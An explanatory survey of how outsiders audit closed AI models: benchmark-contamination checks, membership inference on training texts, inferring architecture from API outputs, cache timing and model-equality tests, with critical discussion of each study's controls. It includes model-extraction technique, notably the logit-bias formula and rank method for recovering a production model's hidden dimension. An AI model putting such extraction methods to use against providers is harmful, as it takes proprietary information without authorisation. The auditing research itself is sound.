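The most direct evidence that a model has been exposed to a benchmark is that it writes out a test item it was not given. Qin and colleagues found many cases in *base models*, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave four open base models a few solved examples and one test question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them continue writing past the answer. A base model usually continues by inventing more questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote the next questions in the benchmark, with the correct answers.

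An item counted only if the question, its options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing. For code, the whole reference program had to match.

| Share of test items reproduced | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
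| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one HumanEval problem. Greater difficulty or general brittleness could explain a fall in score but not such a match, so the controls for them are unnecessary here. The main alternative to leakage as an explanation for a match is overlap within the benchmark. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as leakage.

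Reproducing a benchmark item shows that a model was exposed to it, but not how much the exposure raised the model's score. Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment can be too harsh. It reduces ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, although the model could probably have solved many of the reproduced problems without having seen them. Exposure to the reproduced items raised each score by between zero and the full reduction.

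A benchmark may have been in the training data even if researchers find no reproductions of it. Hayes and colleagues found that even the texts most easily identified as training data could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to reproduce. The method also suits open base models much better than closed products. Qin and colleagues disabled every signal that normally ends a response, but the company decides when a closed model stops writing. Later training also teaches models to answer the question and stop, so a closed model may have memorised a benchmark without ever continuing from one question to the next.

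### Withholding the code

A tester can also remove information that the model should need for a task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults in public software projects, which a model has to fix. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (December 2025), Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan gave two Claude models only the description of each fault, or the description and a list of file paths, and asked which files needed changing. Without the code, a model has to infer the answer from clues in the description or from what it learned in training.

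The researchers ran the same test on two other collections of faults, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. The models performed about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on these two, and about six times as well at finding the edited files when given only the description. The researchers conclude that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks may have been in the training data. OpenAI also cited leakage into training data, along with faulty tests, when it abandoned the benchmark in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

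But a model can know a project without knowing a particular task. SWE-bench draws on a few widely used projects, and a model could learn how their files are organised from manuals, discussions and the code itself. Descriptions of faults may also mention file names more often in one collection than another. A closer comparison would use faults from the same projects that were reported after the model's training ended, and remove any file names from the descriptions. If the model finds the right files equally often for these faults, its success reflects general knowledge of the project.

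Anthropic used better controls in a study of 21 known software bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and also asked about invented bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled three of the real bugs, but it claimed to remember the invented ones about as often, so those three are not evidence of memory. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most 1 of the 11 disclosed later. One would expect this split if recall depended on what had been published before training.

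The study also gives some idea of how much recall matters once the model has the code. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs, including five of the nine that no model had recognised, so it found 10 of the other 12. If recognition made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs, yet it also did better on the 12, finding four of them and only one of the nine. The recognised bugs may therefore have been easier to find, perhaps because easily found bugs were disclosed earlier. Recall does not explain how Mythos 5.2 found the five unrecognised bugs, unless it had memorised them in a form that the questions failed to bring out.

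### Higher scores on damaged questions

Damaging a question should lower a model's score, so an improvement would be surprising. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, use this idea to look for contamination. In their control condition, one copy of a model passes on a question as fully as it can, and a second copy answers from that message alone. In the other condition, $m$ copies each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined messages. The quantity of interest is

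$$G_m=\hat s_{\text{damaged},m}-\hat s_{\text{control}}$$

where the two terms are the scores on the same 100 multiple-choice questions.

Song and colleagues argue that $G_m$ should not be consistently above zero on a benchmark the model has never seen. They found gains above the control in many models, though the size of the gains varied widely. They attribute the gains to the fragments together containing enough cues for the model to recall the question or something similar.

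Several damaged messages can also help for ordinary reasons. Different copies delete different parts of the question, so their messages together may preserve all of it, and one copy may express a difficult point more clearly than the original. The copies can reason while they rewrite, so they may also pass on a partial solution, even if their instructions forbid them to state the answer. Song and colleagues allow for some benefit from combining messages but assume it is small. They also predict that more wrong answers will become right as the number of copies grows, which would happen under either explanation.

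Testing several values of $m$ makes a chance improvement more likely. If a tester tried five values and the damage had no effect on accuracy, at least one would still beat the control about five times in six, ignoring ties. Repeated runs would show whether a gain was stable. To separate memory from the benefit of combining messages, the tester would need to run the same procedure on newly written questions of similar difficulty. An equal gain on those questions could not come from memory of the benchmark.

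## Tests of closed models for particular training texts

Unlike a benchmark task, a novel or news article has no answer that a tester can alter. To find out whether a company trained a model on such a text, researchers test whether the model can recognise the exact wording, measure how probable the wording is according to the model, or test whether the model can reproduce the text.

### Picking the real passage from paraphrases

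*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises passages from a book. The tester takes a passage, has another model write three paraphrases of it, and asks the model under test which of the four versions is verbatim. Because models tend to favour certain answer letters, the tester repeats the question with the options in all 24 possible orders. A book with 30 passages therefore yields 720 answers, and its score is the share that are correct. Books published after the model's training ended show what score to expect for a book the model was not trained on.

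ChatGPT picked the real passage 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73% of the time on books published by 2021, mostly bestsellers, compared with 25% for guessing. These scores are hard to interpret alone, because a model may pick out human writing by its style. Ten people who took the quiz scored only about 34% and did slightly worse on the older books than on the new ones, but a model may notice features that people miss.

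Duarte and colleagues did not know which books the companies had used. They point out that people quote and discuss bestsellers widely online, so a model could recognise a famous passage without having trained on the book itself. They also tested academic papers, which are common in training data. Claude 2.1's scores distinguished papers published before 2022 from those published in 2023 with an AUC of 0.91.

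### Technical books behind a paywall

Using less famous books reduces the problem of quotation. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, applied the quiz to 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, split into 13,962 paragraphs. The publisher shows the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four free online, and charges for the rest. Recognition of the paid text could mean that OpenAI trained on material it had no licence to use. The authors declare a conflict of interest because Tim O'Reilly runs the publisher and the O'Reilly Foundation partly funded the work.

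The study compared books published before a model's training cutoff year with books published after that year. This left 24 books for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and 26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives AUCs for whole books, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Correct answers on newer books | AUC, paid text | AUC, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.86) |
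| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.84) |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) |

Only GPT-4o shows clear signs of recognising the paid text. The intervals are wide because only five of the 24 books used to test it are newer than its training data. Pairing each of those five with each of the 19 older books gives 95 pairs, and GPT-4o scored higher on the older book in about 78 of them. When Rosenblat and colleagues randomly shuffled the books between the two groups, only 1.4% of the shuffles produced an AUC as high.

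Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the older and newer books could differ in ways unrelated to training. The quiz limits this problem because the real passage and its paraphrases mention the same products and dates. The style of the originals could still have changed over time, making them easier or harder to tell from a paraphrase. GPT-4o mini serves as a control because its training data ended on the same date and it was tested on the same books. Its AUC was near 0.5. The control is imperfect because GPT-4o mini was also worse at spotting human writing in the newer books, so it might have missed a difference in style that GPT-4o could detect.

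Rosenblat and colleagues also moved the dividing date. If style drifted steadily, false dates should separate the books about as well as the true one, October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. At the paragraph level, earlier dates gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, and the true date gave 0.635. However, the interval around 0.635 runs from 0.50 to 0.75, which includes the results for the false dates.

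Some false dates after October 2023 gave even higher AUCs, which led the researchers to check the five newer books. The publisher had released draft chapters of two of them before the training data ended. Leaving out one of the two, *Building Green Software*, raised GPT-4o's AUC on all text from 0.79 to 0.86, as one would expect if the model had trained on the drafts. But the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the anomaly, and only three newer books remain that GPT-4o could not have trained on in draft.

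The choice of paraphrasing model does not seem to explain the result. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.74 with the original paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.85 with paraphrases by Gemma and 0.81 with paraphrases by Qwen. The apparent gap between paid and free text disappeared when the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter (AUC 0.80) with the first paid one (AUC 0.74), so they do not claim that GPT-4o recognises text better because it is behind a paywall.

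The results suggest that GPT-4o was trained on text from some of these books, but they don't show where OpenAI got it. All the books were in LibGen, a collection of pirated texts. Rosenblat and colleagues also mention excerpts on public websites and passages that users pasted into conversations as possible sources.

The quiz may become less useful as models improve. The share of correct answers on newer books rose from 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 78% for GPT-4o, and Rosenblat and colleagues expect the difference between seen and unseen paragraphs to become undetectable once that share passes about 96%. Models that reason before answering might reach that level sooner, because they could compare the four styles at length.

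### Estimating a text's probability word by word

Niu and colleagues' method, which they call WPMIA, looks for a weaker trace than recognition: whether the words of a text are more probable under the model than they should be. It works with text-only access, in these steps:

1. Submit the text up to a given word, ask for the next word only, and repeat this $M$ times.
2. Compare each reply with the true next word and give partial credit for a similar meaning.
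3. Average the credits to estimate the true word's probability, and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat for every word and average the logarithms.
5. Do all of this three times: with nothing before the text, with seven presumed non-members before it, and with seven presumed members before it.

If the replies are $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_M$, the estimated probability of the true word $x_i$ after the context $c$ is

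$$\hat p(x_i\mid c)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(\frac{\cos(x_i,\hat x_j)-1}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\cos$ measures how similar two words are in meaning, up to 1 for the same word. The constant $\tau$, which is unrelated to the model's temperature, sets how generous the partial credit is. It was 0.1 in the tests on closed models. An exact match then earns a credit of 1, a word with a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.14, and one with a similarity of 0.3 earns almost nothing. If ten replies include three exact matches, two words at 0.8 and five at 0.3, the estimate is 0.33.

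The final score compares the three average log-probabilities:

$$S(x)=\frac{\widehat{LL}^{\text{non-member}}(x)-\widehat{LL}^{\text{member}}(x)}{\widehat{LL}^{\text{none}}(x)}$$

The superscripts show what precedes the text. Suppose a text's average is −2.0 alone, −2.6 after the non-members and −2.1 after the members. Its score is (−2.6 + 2.1)/(−2.0) = 0.25. If another text has averages of −2.4, −2.3 and −2.4, its score is −0.04. The higher score is stronger evidence of membership, because unfamiliar material tends to lower a text's probability more if the model trained on that text.

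Niu and colleagues tested three closed models on 120 presumed members and 120 presumed non-members from WikiMIA-25, a set of short Wikipedia passages. The AUC was 0.663 for Claude-4.5-Haiku, 0.782 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.910 for GPT-5-Chat. With ten replies per word, testing each model took about 240,000 requests, which cost $78 for Gemini and $267 for GPT-5-Chat.

With so few texts, the margins of error are about 0.07 for the Claude result and 0.04 for the GPT-5-Chat result. Results from different laboratories can differ by more than this. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) reported an AUC of 0.867 for their method, SimMIA, on Claude-4.5-Haiku. When Niu and colleagues ran SimMIA on the same model and benchmark, they got 0.605. The gap is about six times its standard error, so the choice of texts is unlikely to explain it. The two groups may have used different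 passages before the text, or the service may have changed between the experiments.

### Passages about 2016 and passages about 2025

Yi and Li took WikiMIA-25's members from Wikipedia events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members from events added between March and September 2025. A program that could infer each passage's date would therefore reach an AUC of 1 without querying any model. How well the wording reveals the date is unknown, because Niu and colleagues compared WPMIA only with other tests that query a model. Classifiers that don't query the model have done well on an earlier benchmark of this kind.

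The labels are also assumed. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed that the older passages were in the training data, and if a company kept collecting text after March 2025, some passages labeled as non-members were in the training data.

WPMIA's extra passages may make the problem with dates worse. The seven non-members placed before a text all concern 2025, and the seven members all concern 2015 or 2016. A model may well assign a higher probability to a passage about the same period as those before it, so a passage about 2016 would become less probable after the non-members and more probable after the members. Older texts would then get higher scores even if the model had trained on none of them.

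Results on models with public training data support this suspicion. The table gives AUCs from Niu and colleagues for Pythia-6.9B on Wikipedia passages. ReCaLL is an earlier test that uses the model's real probabilities and places only non-members before the text being tested. In MIMIR, members and non-members come from the same collection, so they are not separated by date.

| Test | WikiMIA (non-members from 2023) | WikiMIA-25 (non-members from 2025) | MIMIR (no division by date) |
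|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.635 | 0.730 | 0.664 |
| ReCaLL | 0.861 | 0.961 | 0.652 |
| WPMIA | 0.848 | 0.890 | 0.655 |

Placing other passages before the text improves the AUC by about 0.2 when the groups differ in date, but does not improve it otherwise. Across all seven sources in MIMIR, WPMIA averaged 0.731 and loss alone averaged 0.744. WPMIA has to estimate probabilities from replies, which could explain its slightly lower score, but ReCaLL uses the actual probabilities and did not improve on loss alone either.

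In the first row, loss alone separated members from non-members better when the non-members were newer, even though Pythia trained on neither group of non-members. A wider gap in time seems to make the task easier even when the model's training is the same, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Niu and colleagues tested what happens when the passages placed before the text are mislabeled. They used Pythia-6.9B and the older WikiMIA, so the results do not measure the effect on closed models.

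| Passages placed before the text | AUC | Members caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Seven members and seven non-members, correctly labelled | 0.848 | 27.9% |
| One passage from each group swapped | 0.798 | 15.8% |
| Three passages from each group swapped | 0.487 | 6.1% |
| All 14 shuffled at random | 0.481 | 5.1% |
| Correctly labelled computer code | 0.565 | 8.1% |
| Artificial passages written by models | 0.753 | 14.8% |

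The collapse after three swaps would happen whether the method detects membership or date, because each group then contains four passages of one kind and three of the other, which makes the groups nearly alike. The result for computer code is more informative. Those passages were correctly labeled but were nothing like the texts under test, and the AUC was close to chance. The method therefore depends heavily on resemblance between the text and the passages before it, as it would if it mainly detected date or topic.

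Outsiders testing a closed model have no confirmed training texts to place before the text they are testing. Niu and colleagues suggest using older public documents as likely training texts and newly written ones as texts the model was not trained on, but the two groups then differ in date again. Using artificial passages avoids the need to know which texts were in the training data, but makes the test somewhat less accurate.

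A better control would be a model trained on neither group of passages. GPT-2 XL's training data excluded Wikipedia, so WPMIA should score near 0.5 on WikiMIA-25 with that model if it detects only whether passages were in the training data. A high AUC would suggest that it also detects the passages' dates, or the model's knowledge of older events from other sources. Until someone runs such a control, the figure of 0.910 shows that WPMIA can use GPT-5-Chat to separate passages about 2016 from passages about 2025, but not that it can tell which older passages OpenAI used.

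### What a flag is worth

Suppose for now that the error rates are right. Across the three closed models, WPMIA caught an average of 42% of members with a false positive rate of 5%. If a share $b$ of the candidate texts are members, the share of flags that are correct is

$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.42\,b}{0.42\,b+0.05\,(1-b)}$$

If half of the candidates are members, about 89% of flags are correct. If 1% are, the figure is about 8%. The results vary by model:

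| Model | Members caught | Correct flags if half are members | Correct flags if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 22.1% | 82% | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.5% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3% | 93% | 12% |

Testers usually don't know the share of members, and their estimate of it depends on what else they know. Before any test, a novel found in a pirated collection that the company is known to have downloaded is much more likely to be a member than a random web page.

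The 5% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because only about six of the roughly 120 non-members determine the threshold. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If it is 10%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 89% to 81% when half of the candidates are members, and from 8% to 4% when 1% are.

Differences in date could cause more false positives, because the non-members used to set the threshold were all from 2025, while publishers and authors mostly ask about older texts. If WPMIA responded only to dates, it would flag 42% of older non-members, the same rate as for members, and a flag would not be evidence of membership. Near-duplicates in the training data would raise the false positive rate further.

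### Reproducing the text

Even if WPMIA's 5% false-positive rate is accurate, it is only 8.4 times as likely to flag a text the model trained on as one it didn't. Raising the probability that a text was in the training data from 1% to 90% takes evidence that is about 890 times as likely if the model trained on it. A long verbatim match can be that strong. Suppose someone who had never seen a 50-word passage could guess each next word correctly 80% of the time, which is generous for ordinary prose. They would get all 50 words right about once in 70,000 attempts. If a model that trained on the passage reproduces it even 5% of the time, a match is about 3,500 times as likely from that model as from the guesser.

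A match also largely avoids the problem of dates, because familiarity with the topics of 2016 is not enough to reproduce a passage word for word. A match is much weaker evidence if the text is short or formulaic, if the tester's prompt gave part of it away, or if the tester made thousands of attempts and reported only the best. It cannot show which copy of the text the company used.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses partial reproduction of a text to score whether it was in a model's training data. Its N-gram Coverage Attack gives the model the beginning of the text, samples several continuations and measures how much of the true ending each one reproduces. One version calculates the share of words in the true ending that belong to a matching sequence of at least $L$ words. For example, if $L$ is 4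 and a continuation shares one run of eight words and another of three with a 20-word ending, only the run of eight counts, so the coverage is 40%. The tester can then take the highest coverage among the continuations, since even one close match is unlikely for a text that wasn't in the training data.

On the older WikiMIA, the method reached an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for the DE-COP quiz. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark separates the groups by date, so they built a harder one from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from 2016 and one from 2024 or later. The topics are therefore the same, but the newer version may be a near-duplicate of a member because it shares many sentences with older versions in the training data.

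They found newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, harder to test than GPT-3.5 and suggest that privacy protections are improving. Yet Rosenblat and colleagues found stronger signs of recognition in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The studies used different texts, but both findings could be true, because the model only has to pick a letter in the quiz, while in the coverage test it has to write out the passage. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to recite its sources, the coverage test would work less well on it even if it had memorised just as much. A tester could check this by asking GPT-4o to continue famous passages that every large model must have seen many times in training. If it won't continue those either, its low scores on other texts are little evidence of whether it was trained on them.

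OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of verbatim recall by closed models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, the reference fix and the tests. It could change its approach over 15 turns while another model judged how much new detail each reply contained. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and staff reviewed the published examples.

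In the strongest example, Gemini was given only a task's identification number and wrote out details of the description and the whole fix, including the file, the line numbers and a small change to a pattern that checks usernames.

The other two examples are less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and several lines of code that the fix had deleted. Those lines had been part of the project's public code, so the model could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact new condition from the fix, including a password check that the hint did not mention. OpenAI says that the model produced the exact fix, but it put the condition in a different place from the reference.

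OpenAI does not say what share of the tasks each model could reproduce. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI might also have a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make rivals look better. This possible motive is no reason to doubt the Gemini match, because anyone can compare it with the published fix.

Failure to reproduce a text is much weaker evidence about whether a model was trained on it than success is. Duarte and colleagues gave closed models the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted a continuation as correct if it closely matched the next 32. No model correctly continued a passage from a recently published book. ChatGPT completed 1.4% of passages from the older books and Claude 2.1 completed 8.0%, although both models recognised the real passage far more often than chance. Some models also refuse such requests.

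If a model can reproduce 5% of the passages it trained on and none that it didn't, failure to reproduce one passage lowers the probability that it trained on that passage only from 50% to 49%. Failures on many passages from one book are stronger evidence only if they are independent, and a filter or a tendency to refuse could cause all of them. OpenAI's search found fewer and milder cases on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. This suggests less exposure than for SWE-bench Verified, but the models could have trained on those fixes without being able to reproduce them.

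## Inferring architecture and detecting undisclosed model changes

Companies seldom publish a model's architecture, and asking the model about it rarely works. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, repeatedly questioned several open models about their identity. The models gave at most a family name and a developer, and questions about their size or numerical precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. Instructing a model to claim it was another company's made even the family name unreliable. Outsiders therefore have to infer a model's design from patterns in its outputs or response times.

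### Classifiers trained on known models

A second model can learn to infer a model's design from its outputs by training on models whose design is known. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this method using a set of about 11,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits. The classifiers differed in 12 attributes, such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the part of the dataset used for training. The researchers sent 100 digit images to each of 5,000 classifiers, trained a "metamodel" to predict the attributes from the outputs, and tested it on 1,000 other classifiers.

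| What each classifier returned | Average accuracy of the metamodel |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 34.9% |
| The most likely digit | 39.5% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| Probabilities | 73.4% |
| Probabilities, with specially designed images | 80.1% |

The most likely digit reveals little because good classifiers nearly always agree on it. They differ more in how they rank the wrong answers.

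Oh and colleagues designed each image by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary digit until classifiers with a particular attribute labelled it differently from those without it. One image tests for max-pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Classifiers with this step tend to label the test image "1" and those without it "0", so a single query correctly shows about 95% of the time whether a classifier uses max-pooling.

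The metamodel did worse on classifiers unlike those it was trained on. When it was trained only on networks with two or three layers of each kind and tested on networks with four, the version that used designed images kept 81% of its advantage over guessing. When the test networks used a new training algorithm and batch size, it kept 70%. These figures exclude the attributes that were changed, because the metamodel cannot predict an option absent from its training data. The test networks still had the same basic layout and task as those it was trained on.

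In a test on larger image classifiers, the metamodel correctly identified a network's family, out of five, 90% of the time. But it would have assigned a network from a sixth family to one of those five. *DREAM* (2023) notes that the known models must also have the same training data as the target, and proposes a method without this requirement.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, study which queries best distinguish two classes of models. Suppose that the models differ in $r$ independent ways that matter for the classification, and that a share $\rho_\ell$ of the available queries reveals nothing about difference $\ell$. If the tester draws $m$ queries at random and has $n$ models with known labels, the probability that no classifier can beat guessing is at most

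$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^m+\gamma(n)$$

The first term shrinks quickly with more queries. If only one difference matters and 70% of queries don't reveal it, nine queries reduce the term to 4%. The second term depends on the number of labelled models, so more queries do not reduce it. In one simulation, the class depended on ten yes-or-no features, which allow 1,024 combinations, and with only 100 labelled models, no number of queries helped.

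Helm and colleagues also estimate from the labelled models which queries are informative. In a task to determine whether a system could retrieve restricted company documents, about ten of these queries reduced the error almost to zero, given 80 labelled systems. Another task was to detect whether a model's fine-tuning data included questions about politics, using 100 versions of the same small open model.

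Like the metamodel, Helm and colleagues' approach has the weakness that the unknown model must resemble the known ones. The theorem assumes that it comes from the same distribution as they do. An outsider has no collection of known models comparable to a leading closed model, and a classifier trained on small open models would produce a result for it even if the comparison were invalid.

### Hidden dimension and the rank of the output matrix

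One architectural property can be measured without a collection of similar models. At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state $h$. The length of this list is the *hidden dimension*. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, which has one row per token, to get the logits:

$$z=Wh$$

Suppose the hidden dimension $d$ is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. One prompt produces the logits (2, −1, 4, 0) and another produces (1, 3, 0, 2). If a third prompt's hidden state equals twice the first plus three times the second, its logits must be (7, 7, 8, 6). As long as the first two hidden states are not multiples of each other, every other prompt's logits are a linear combination of the first two prompts' logits.

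The *rank* of the matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. If the outsider collects logits for more than $d$ sufficiently varied prompts and more than $d$ tokens, the rank stops growing at $d$. Log-probabilities work almost as well, because they differ from the logits only by a constant for each prompt, which adds at most one to the rank. Rounding errors make every row slightly different, so the outsider looks for the point where the remaining variation drops to the level of noise.

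Two papers from 2024 applied this to commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, estimated a hidden dimension of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Both methods used the logit bias setting to recover probabilities that the interface did not show. In one version, the outsider lowers the logit of a token $t$ by 1 and records how the log-probability of the most likely token changes from $y$ to $y'$. The probability of $t$ is then

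$$p_t=\frac{e^{\,y-y'}-1}{e^{-1}-1}$$

If $t$ has a probability of 1%, lowering its logit raises the other log-probability by about 0.006. Repeating this for every token gives a complete row of the matrix. Providers responded by removing or restricting logit bias and the lists of alternative tokens. Some of the newest models do not return log-probabilities at all.

### NightVision

Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision for interfaces that return only the log-probability of the token the model chose. The outsider sends each prompt many times and records whichever tokens appear. The rank calculation needs a complete matrix, so it can use only tokens that appeared in response to every prompt in the set. NightVision uses a temperature of 2 and prompts of five random characters, including emoji and Braille, because their continuations are hard to predict and therefore varied.

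Filling the matrix takes an enormous number of replies. If a model has 100,000 equally likely tokens and the outsider sends each of 20,000 prompts a million times, any given token has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in the replies to every prompt. With half as many replies per prompt, that chance is practically zero. NightVision reduces the number of replies needed by discarding the prompts and tokens with the most missing entries.

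To estimate depth, the number of layers, NightVision sends long prompts and asks for very short answers. It assumes that the response time $T$ for a prompt of $\ell$ tokens is approximately

$$T\approx\beta L\ell^2 d+\alpha$$

where $L$ is the depth and open models of known size supply the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The time depends on the product of $L$ and $d$, so a hidden dimension that is 20% too low makes the estimated depth 25% too high. A further formula converts $L$ and $d$ into a parameter count.

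Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models. Its estimates of the hidden dimension had an average error of 23%; they were exact for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error in depth and parameter count was about 53% when the researchers supplied the correct hidden dimension. When the method also had to estimate the larger models' hidden dimensions, the average errors were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The two sets of averages cover different selections of models, which may explain why the depth error was smaller when the hidden dimension was not supplied.

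The largest errors in estimating hidden dimension, 49% to 64%, may come from too few replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, the search covered only 1,655 to 3,077 even with the maximum budget. In such cases, the estimate is only a lower bound. A model with a larger hidden dimension would need more data, and an outsider who doesn't know the true value can't easily tell whether the sample was large enough.

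The parameter formula can also underestimate the total size of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Given the correct depth and hidden dimension of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the formula with its default settings gives 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the 3.4 billion the model uses per token but far below its total of 30.5 billion.

NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, and the largest runs used about 800 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost between $200,000 and $800,000 per model. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the older logit bias method would cost about $13,500 at the same price. A full NightVision run also involves 20 billion replies, which would take 231 days to collect at 1,000 per second. The provider would have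 to leave the model unchanged for that whole period.

NightVision compares thousands of unrelated prompts, whereas most methods for inferring robustness or membership compare an input with slightly altered copies of itself. It changes single characters only when searching for prompts with varied continuations.

Ellis and colleagues also describe a method by Li, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which needs only text. It estimates a model's size from the share of obscure factual questions the model answers correctly, using open models of known size for comparison. The result depends on training data as well as size, since a small model trained on the relevant facts many times could outscore a larger one trained on them once.

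### Prompt caching

Small changes are more useful for detecting a *prompt cache*, which stores the calculations for a prompt so the provider can reuse them. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues compared response times for prompts that could and could not benefit from a cache. A tester can do this by sending a long prompt, then another with the same beginning but a different ending. If prompts that share a beginning with an earlier one consistently get faster responses than prompts with new beginnings, the provider is probably reusing the calculations for the shared part.

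Whether a cache still helps after a prompt's ending changes can reveal part of the model's architecture. In a *decoder-only* model, the calculations for each token depend only on that token and those before it, so the stored calculations for the beginning remain valid when the ending changes. In a model that reads in both directions, a new ending alters the calculations for the whole text, so a cache can help only if the entire prompt is the same.

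Gu and colleagues concluded from response times that an OpenAI embedding model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, for example to find similar documents. Because it returns no text, tests that analyse a model's wording don't work on it.

Network delays and server load also affect response times, so the tester has to send the two kinds of prompt in random order and repeat the measurement. Suppose cached prompts take 300 milliseconds on average and uncached prompts take 350, both with a standard deviation of 100. After 100 requests of each kind, the difference is about 3.5 times its standard error. A tester who found no difference would learn little about the architecture, because the provider may not use a cache.

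### Model equality testing

A provider can change a model without announcing it, for example by fine-tuning it or by *quantising* it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies from an interface with replies from a reference model to the same prompts. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. If $k$ is that count, scaled to a standard range, the distance between the reference $P$ and the interface $Q$ is

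$$D(P,Q)=E_{P,P}[k]+E_{Q,Q}[k]-2E_{P,Q}[k]$$

For example, suppose two reference replies match at 10 positions on average, two interface replies at 12, and a reference reply and an interface reply at 9. Before scaling, the distance is 10 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 4. It would be close to zero if the same model had produced all the replies. The tester can find out how large a distance chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling the replies between the two groups and recalculating the distance.

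With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected quantisation and watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false alarm rate of 5%. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. For these results the test compared tokens, but many interfaces return only text, which makes detection harder. The table gives the detection rates from text alone when the reference model is Llama 3.1 8B.

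| What the interface actually serves | Detected |
|---|---|
| The same model with 8-bit weights | 7% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
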